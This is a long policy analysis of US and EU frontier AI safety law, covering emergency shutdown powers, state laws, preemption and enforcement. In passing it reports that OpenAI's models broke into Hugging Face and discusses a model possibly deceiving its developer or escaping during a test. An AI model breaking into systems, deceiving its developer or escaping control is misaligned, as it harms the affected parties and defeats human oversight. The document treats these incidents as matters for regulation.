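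Those who prefer the court model can reply that judges sometimes act within hours. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's draft, acknowledges that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the company. But he thinks the comparison with workplaces is misleading, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also points out that the government's only source inside the company would probably be the evaluator the developer chose. A heavier burden of proof for Commerce would therefore make its case depend more on someone the developer pays.

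The fear of political misuse comes from recent experience. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism by designating the company a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says that the "catch" in Lieu's bill is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. A Secretary who could take a company's main product offline for 45 days might win concessions through a private threat, without issuing an order that a court or Congress could review.

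Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously but answers that the government already stops models in an improvised way, as it did with Fable 5. He would prefer a formal power that developers could quickly challenge in court. The Pentagon case partly supports relying on judges. On March 26, about a month after the Pentagon acted, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. But the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation, and a month offline would hurt a developer far more than a month without Pentagon contracts.

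Mowshowitz is right that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterward. The FRONTIER Act gives it that power but makes the developer wait too long for a judge to review the order. Congress could let the Secretary's order take effect immediately and expire after 14 days unless a federal court found adequate evidence for it. This would barely slow the government down, because the model would stay offline while the judge considered the case. A Secretary acting for political reasons would have to defend the order in court within two weeks.

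### Constitutional limits

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take a company's property without due process, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials immediately halt a surface mine if it put the public in imminent danger, because a prompt hearing afterward was enough. However, that law required an answer within five days to a mine operator's request for temporary relief. The FRONTIER Act allows 14 days to answer a request to lift an order and 30 days for a hearing, so an order issued without notice would be open to challenge.

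The bill's exception for constitutional claims may also be too narrow. It covers a claim that the emergency power, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. If C claimed that the Secretary had issued an order to punish it for its politics, the government could reply that C was challenging the order, not the power. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so C might still get a hearing, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

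The AI Kill Switch Act has a different weakness, because it lets Homeland Security impose fines after its own hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. A developer facing a $20 million daily fine would claim the same right. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by requiring the attorney general to sue in court.

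The First Amendment question is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, whether a chatbot's answers are speech. If they are, an order blocking a model before its release would resemble a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone hears it, which courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin did temporarily block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the order.

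The government's best argument would be that it is restricting what a model can do, regardless of the ideas the model expresses. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data, not about the content of the videos.

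An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could meet that standard. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly accessible, and the Secretary can restrict a particular use or group of users instead of the whole model. A complete shutdown over one dangerous skill would be harder to defend if a filter could block that skill.

Even a narrow order would be illegal if the Secretary's real purpose was to punish a developer for its views. The government's stated reasons are important evidence of that purpose, and the Cato Institute complained that the June action against Anthropic came "without any public explanation". The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give written reasons for every order and to publish final orders, with redactions. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, even one that took a model offline for 45 days.

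## State and European laws that already bind developers

Schumer was right that binding every developer takes legislation. Congress has passed none of these bills, but states have passed their own laws, and Firm C already has legal safety duties. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow on January 1, 2027. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. All of these laws apply whether or not a company sells to the government or has promised it anything.

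### The three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. All three set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. They treat a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

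Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments for each new model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and audits.

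| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
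| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, although New York's regulator can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

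These duties have large gaps. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied Firm C's best model and nobody was hurt, C would not have to tell any of the three states. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so California's reporting duty would apply only if a model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control.

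In California and New York, the fines apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents, but neither statute sets a fine for failing to do so. The research company from an earlier example, with $12 billion in spending and no revenue, would not need a safety framework in any of the three states.

SB 53 also sets no minimum quality for a framework. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) cites xAI, which complies by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. New York's new AI office can write rules and may ask for more information. The Illinois law doesn't explicitly let its agency write rules, so Bullock fears the same competition among lenient auditors there as under Anthropic's draft.

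California protects whistleblowers better than the FRONTIER Act does. Developers there may not punish employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act does not.

California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. A federal contract could therefore release one developer from a state duty that still binds developers without such a contract.

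### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta's office was also looking closely at Anthropic.

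California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

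Public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine, lets the government sue over conduct that endangers a community, and California could have used it without SB 53. SB 53 would help with a claim that OpenAI misled people, because it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a fine of $1 million per violation would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court order changing how the company tests its models would matter much more, and a judge can issue one under nuisance law.

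### Why a state can regulate a developer based elsewhere

A state can generally set safety rules for products sold to its residents, even if they are made elsewhere. California also has the simpler argument that several leading developers are headquartered there. New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If Firm C trained its model in Texas and sold access to one customer in Buffalo, the act would cover that model. Firm C could avoid the law by refusing all business in New York, but few developers would give up a market that size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard.

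The main constitutional limit comes from the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts infer from it that a state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders or place a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. An AI developer would therefore find it hard to argue that a state where people use its chatbot can't regulate it merely because its laboratory is in another state.

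The current state laws should survive most commerce clause challenges because they treat local and outside companies alike, and a developer can comply with all three by meeting the strictest deadline. A challenge would be stronger if two states made contradictory demands, or if New York tried to set security rules for a model that nobody in New York builds or uses. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits, so the outcome for a much more expensive law is hard to predict. Bullock thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep New York from regulating California companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

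### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including those based in the United States. A company outside the Union must first appoint a representative there. Most providers must document how they built the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

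The Act adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is one-tenth of the American one. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside the FRONTIER Act and all three state laws but be subject to Europe's strictest duties. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its infrastructure from attackers.

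These duties go further than California's, because a provider must test the model and reduce its risks, not only publish a plan and follow it. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still binds both companies.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's February 2026 annualized revenue of $14 billion, the maximum fine would be $420 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million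 per violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Whether the Act covers internal models is much less certain. Its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. But its preamble suggests that a model can count as being on the market if the company uses it to provide a service to others. If Firm C used a model in California only to design its next model, and never offered the first one to anyone, it would have a good argument that the Act didn't apply.

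It is less clear whether European safety duties apply to a model that C is still testing for a later European release. Commission guidance treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission could argue that the safety duties begin well before release, while C would cite the exemption for testing. The same dispute would arise if the model escaped during a test. California, New York and Illinois avoid this dispute by expressly requiring large developers to address internal use.

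### Federal attempts to override state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state laws on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal statute can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Federal law sets a ceiling for the riskiest medical devices, so states cannot add their own safety requirements. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, Illinois could shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

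In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI rules, without creating federal safety duties to replace them. A later compromise shortened the ban to five years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban covered laws that would "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and in July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from a budget bill.

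Trump then tried something similar through an executive order. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) reports that his order of December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered inconsistent with federal policy. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot preempt one without authority from Congress. To challenge a state law, the Justice Department needed legal grounds, and there was no federal safety statute for frontier models that the law could contradict. The department could still argue that a state had burdened interstate commerce, or had violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish information.

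New York completed the RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois passed its own law that summer. Before signing it, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. California also went ahead with SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were still examining its implementation in November 2026, and they expect the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

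### The preemption clauses in the 2026 bills

The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Its transparency and outside verification requirements would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper.

Bullock expects that courts would have read this clause broadly. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. In the same way, a state law about selling chatbots might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced, for example, a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is more concerned about the stronger state laws it would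 have prevented over the following three years. For these reasons he judges the draft "net-negative", though he praises its safety duties.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause, according to King, and the sponsors narrowed it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The preemption clause has no expiration date, but states could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. Bullock had said that replacing state transparency, audit and reporting laws with strong federal equivalents would be a reasonable trade, and called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

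The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. King says the clause covers new state laws, which would leave SB 53 in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it targets statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which supports Trahan's reading, but a court would have to decide what "new" means. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by naming the three laws in the bill.

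The U.S. House of Representatives text also preempts state rules for more developers than it regulates. Its preemption clause defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, with no computing threshold. A developer whose model fell just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill, and no state could require it to publish a safety plan. Limiting the clause to companies that the bill regulates would close this gap.

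Anthropic's draft is similar in scope and also exempts child safety laws, according to Hashim. Bonta's nuisance suit could probably continue under the FRONTIER Act, because nuisance law applies to every kind of business. But Anthropic's draft would bar state courts from ordering suspensions, so in a case like his, a California judge might be unable to order OpenAI to stop using a dangerous model.

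### Whether one national rule would bind companies more

Supporters of a single national rule point out that AI crosses state lines. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". In a statement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, contrasted uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork. King warns that contradictory state laws could force a company to build separate products or leave a state.

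So far the state laws mostly match, because New York and Illinois copied so much from California. California and New York can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole law, provided the federal rules also require equivalent audits. Congress could therefore set a minimum standard without making companies report every incident under several systems. But Hashim expects stronger state laws soon, and they may not match so well.

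Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, which is that Washington has far more capacity than any state to write and enforce complicated technical rules. This supports passing a federal statute, but Congress could pass one without forbidding states from going further.

A federal ceiling on state rules could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. Suppose the president signs the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, and courts accept Trahan's reading of the preemption clause. The clause would take effect immediately, so California could no longer enforce its requirement that large developers publish and follow safety frameworks. The federal version of that duty would not begin until March 2028, so for a year a large developer could ignore its framework without violating either law. The Illinois audit requirement, due to begin in January 2028, would never take effect.

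The FRONTIER Act would also move some companies into a lower tier. A retailer that earned $20 billion a year and spent $400 million on AI, including one frontier model, would need a framework in California. Under the federal bill it would need only model and incident reports, because it spent less than $1 billion on AI. A research company with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would move to a higher tier, because it is "large" under the federal bill but not under state law.

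The maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would usually be higher than under California law, but California's attorney general can already act without any federal official's help. A hostile administration could obstruct state suits under the FRONTIER Act, so companies could be less likely to pay a fine than under California law.

Anthropic's draft carries a greater risk of this kind because it would displace the state laws and leave only Congress able to strengthen the rules. Illinois at least requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

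A federal ceiling on state rules is easiest to defend where the federal duty is at least as strict as the state one and is already in force. Congress could write that condition into the FRONTIER Act, so that the Act preempts each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect and restores the state's power if the federal duty lapses or a court strikes it down. Developers would still have one set of rules at a time, and an administration could not free them from state law by failing to carry out the federal law.

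## How long executive rules and statutes last

Biden's executive order on AI lasted 448 days. He signed it on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation takes up one line of a long list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump says in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) that he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day.

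Schumer wanted a law to "cement" the order and prevent this. Statutes last longer than executive orders, but a president who dislikes a statute can weaken it in several ways without asking Congress to repeal it.

### Undoing an order, a regulation and a statute

Suppose only an executive order requires Firm C to test its models before release, and a president who opposes that requirement takes office on January 20, 2029. The new president can end it that afternoon by signing another order, without a vote, public comments or a stated reason.

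If the duty is in a regulation, the Commerce Department must normally propose a repeal, take comments and publish a final version that explains the change. Mark and Scher estimate that review and comment would take about 210 days, so the duty could last until mid-August. Supporters of the rule could then sue. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and two years later the Supreme Court held that the administration had not adequately explained why. An agency can change its policy, but it must address the evidence that led to the original rule.

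Recent rules are easier to undo than older ones. Incoming presidents usually freeze rules that agencies have not finished. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can also cancel a newly finished rule by simple majorities in both houses if the president signs the measure. The agency then may not issue a similar rule unless a new law authorizes it.

An agency can also stop enforcing a rule long before repealing it. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, Biden's rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights took effect on January 13, 2025, with a main compliance date of May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce did not send the White House a rule meant to rescind parts of the old one until February 2026, and it withdrew the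 new rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

To repeal a statute, the president needs a majority in the House and usually the votes of 60 senators to end debate. In 2017 Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress and still failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's health insurance law. That December, however, they cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero through a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. The duty to buy insurance stayed in the statute, but with no fine to enforce it. A future Congress might try the same with the fines in an AI safety law.

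### What remained of Biden's order

After the order was revoked, Commerce still had its power under the Defense Production Act but no longer had instructions to make AI developers report their training runs and test results. It had proposed a permanent reporting rule but not finalized it, so the new administration had nothing to repeal and left the rule unfinished. If Commerce had issued the final rule in December 2024, the reporting duty would have stayed in force after the revocation, although the new Congress could have canceled it under the Congressional Review Act.

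Revoking an order does not cancel what agencies have already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. Trump's order told two White House officials to review all of that work and rescind, replace or amend it. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (January 2025) described the future of much of that work as uncertain. It also noted that Trump had left two other Biden orders in place, one on AI infrastructure and one on cybersecurity. He amended the cybersecurity order in June 2025 and revoked the infrastructure order in July.

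The rules for agencies' own use of AI lasted surprisingly well. By July 2024 at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers, and the memoranda that replaced Biden's guidance in April 2025 kept the position, along with the agencies' AI governance boards and public inventories of AI systems. Brookings notes that the deadline for testing AI used in high-impact decisions moved from December 2024 to April 2026, but that agencies now had to disclose any waivers they granted. Both administrations wanted the government to use AI competently, so these rules had support in both parties, but the rules placed no duties on Firm C.

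The AI Safety Institute also outlasted Biden's order, because Commerce had set it up inside NIST, which has its own statute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it kept testing models. But a later secretary could close it, because no statute requires Commerce to have such an office.

Executive policy can also change without an election. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sixteen months later Trump asked developers to let the government examine their best models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, Cameron (2026) calls this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. A developer that had closed its government testing team after Vance's speech would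 have needed to rebuild it.

Such reversals also give developers a reason to want a statute. In *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, Steidler welcomes the new voluntary framework but warns that later orders could revoke it and "potentially impose unreasonable restrictions". He urges the administration to support a bipartisan law on frontier models while it can influence the terms.

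### When a president does not enforce a statute

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business. After that date, a company that distributed or hosted TikTok could owe up to $5,000 for each American user it served. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump made no such certification, but on his first day in office he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. By late September he had issued four more orders delaying enforcement. Only the attorney general could bring a case under the law, and courts rarely review a decision not to bring one.

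The law had some effect even while Trump refused to enforce it. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January 2025 and restored it only in February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them that they would not be penalized. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was $850 billion, and a later administration might have tried to collect some of it. In January 2026, a year after the law's deadline, a group of mostly American investors took control of the American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

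Firm C would face a similar risk if it ignored the FRONTIER Act under a friendly president. The government generally has five years to sue for a civil fine. If C were a large developer and failed to publish a safety framework for a full four-year term, the next attorney general could still sue, and the maximum fine of $1 million a day would total about $1.46 billion. A company that ignores a revoked executive order faces no comparable risk. That president's attorney general could try to protect C by giving up the government's claims in advance, as Bondi did for companies that carried TikTok, but it is unclear whether this would bind a later administration.

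Letting states enforce the law is the best protection against this, because the president cannot fire a state attorney general or forgive a state's claims. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send redacted audit reports directly to the state attorneys general who had opted in, and an independent verification organization could refer violations to them. If a federal lawsuit paused a state's case and then ended without a binding decision on the merits, the state could resume its case.

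These protections still depend on opt-in regulations that a hostile Under Secretary might never write. States also couldn't use the emergency power to stop a model, because only the Secretary of Commerce has it. A president who doesn't want that power used could leave a dangerous model running, and no statute can fully prevent that.

### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

For decades Congress tried to shield some regulators from politics by creating commissions whose members a president could fire only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming such a reason. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

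The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president. That power includes writing rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. A commission that regulated frontier developers would need most of those powers, so Congress probably could not protect the commissioners from being fired by the president.

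In a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such history. The Court also left open whether the president can directly fire "inferior officers", officials who work under a superior and whom a department head can appoint. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be one, but this matters little in practice because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could normally fire them, and the president can fire the Secretary.

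Congress can still require Senate confirmation, set a minimum number of members for a commission to act, or require a supermajority vote that includes the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act, which would be a serious drawback for a safety agency. The rules are better suited to preventing an agency from abusing its power than to making it do its job. For example, a president who wanted no enforcement could leave seats empty until the commission had too few members to make decisions.

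Ordinary procedural duties are more useful, because the Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general rules for how agencies use their powers. An AI safety law can require officials to act by a fixed date, give written reasons and report to Congress. Lawmakers should also be careful about how much discretion they give officials. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back, because the president would probably veto the bill.

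### Withheld money

An agency can do little without funding, even if it keeps all its legal powers. The June draft's authorization of $100 million a year for CAISI did not guarantee the money, because Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law. Steidler reports that CAISI's budget is about $20 million a year and that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed in July that it should rise to $100 million.

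The president can also try to withhold money that Congress has provided. Under a 1974 law, a president may ask Congress to cancel spending and hold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that had less than 45 days left before it expired, so he could hold the money until then. Congress's auditors consider this tactic illegal. But four days before the fiscal year ended, the Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued.

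Fees from developers would be a steadier source of funding. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Under Secretary charge large developers only for the cost of registering them. Congress could raise the full $100 million a year by also charging five very large developers $20 million each. A company must spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years to count as very large, so its fee would be at most 0.6% of its average annual AI spending.

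Independent funding helps only if the agency uses it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual spending bills. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. To guard against this, Congress would have to specify the work the fees must pay for and require the Under Secretary to collect them.

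### Expiry dates and outdated thresholds

An expiry date removes the main advantage of a statute, because opponents can end it by blocking its renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it. The Department of Homeland Security used to inspect about 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities to check their security against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409-1 to extend the program, but a single senator objected to a quick vote and it expired on July 28. Two years later Congress still had not revived it.

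The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, unlike the draft it replaced, whose safety duties would have ended after three years. It is reasonable to make Congress reconsider a law about such a fast-moving technology, but Congress can require a review without letting the law lapse. The bill does this for the verification market by having the Government Accountability Office report on it to Congress every year. The report must include the number of licensed IVOs, so the public would be able to see if an administration refused to license any. The Under Secretary's own annual report covers only safety incidents. Congress should require it to also list the rules the office has failed to issue on time, the license applications it has left unanswered and the violations it has decided not to pursue.

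Technical definitions can become outdated even if everyone wants the law to work. In 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting computers above a certain speed to countries including China and Russia. Computers improved so quickly that by January 2002 presidents had raised the threshold to 95 times its original level. They didn't need a new statute because Congress had let them adjust the threshold after notifying lawmakers.

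In that case the number only had to rise. A computing threshold for AI might need to fall, and the FRONTIER Act does not allow that. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted", and any increase would take at least 180 days to apply. King correctly argues that the bill is drafted so that Congress could later replace the parts that depend on model size without disturbing the rest, but that would still take an act of Congress.

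Other laws and bills provide for updates differently. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a bill that would have required Commerce to recommend changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years, based on what models could do. The recommendations would have taken effect only if Congress acted. In the European Union, the Commission can change its threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Congress could copy most of the European approach by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold after a notice period long enough for Congress to pass a law blocking the change.

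### The office that would run the FRONTIER Act

Critics object that the FRONTIER Act barely creates the office meant to administer it. The bill provides no staff or budget and does not let the Under Secretary pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The June draft gave CAISI special hiring authority and its own section.

The critics are right, and the 180-day deadline for the rules makes the problem worse. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to find an Under Secretary, who would then have to hire people to write them. Even an administration that supported the law might miss the deadline, and one that opposed it could appoint nobody and blame the delay on a lack of money.

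A separate bill from the House Science Committee (2026) handles this better by giving the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would have its own section of the U.S. Code. Congress could pass both bills but keep the center's testing separate from the Under Secretary's regulation, as King recommends, because developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them.

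Unlike other under secretaries of Commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation. Confirmation would let senators question a nominee about qualifications and ties to the industry, and make it harder for a Secretary to install a loyalist quietly. It would also take time and give a hostile president an excuse to leave the post vacant. Congress could require confirmation but name an existing official, such as the director of NIST, to do the job whenever the post is empty.

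The 180-day deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. A court can order an agency to finish an overdue rule, but someone with a right to sue must first bring a case, and the judge will often set a new date. Congress used a stronger method in 1984, when it banned companies from disposing of certain hazardous wastes on land after fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. This gave the companies a reason to want the rules on time. The FRONTIER Act could include strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks that would apply automatically if the Under Secretary missed the deadline. Developers that expected the office to write milder rules would then have a reason to lobby for its staff and budget.

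## Objections to a federal statute and its prospects in Congress

President Trump rejects Schumer's claim. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he wrote on September 14, 2026, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He has a point about existing power, since Commerce took Anthropic's best models offline within hours. But Commerce used an export statute, which gives it no general authority to make developers hire auditors or report accidents. A safeguard that depends on a president's judgment also ends when that president leaves office.

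### Regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb but that don't work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

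The objection that safety rules burden small companies more is economically sound when compliance costs are fixed. If a safety audit costs $5 million regardless of company size, it would take a quarter of the AI budget of a startup that spends $20 million a year on AI, but less than 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $3 billion.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it exempts startups from the expensive duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the July version, audits begin at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, so the $5 million audit would cost the smallest company affected about 1.5% of its yearly AI spending. That largely answers Sacks's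 objection, but the bill might treat a business that customizes a large open-weight model as a frontier developer. Sacks is worried about small custom models of this kind, and Congress should exempt them explicitly.

Exempting small developers also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

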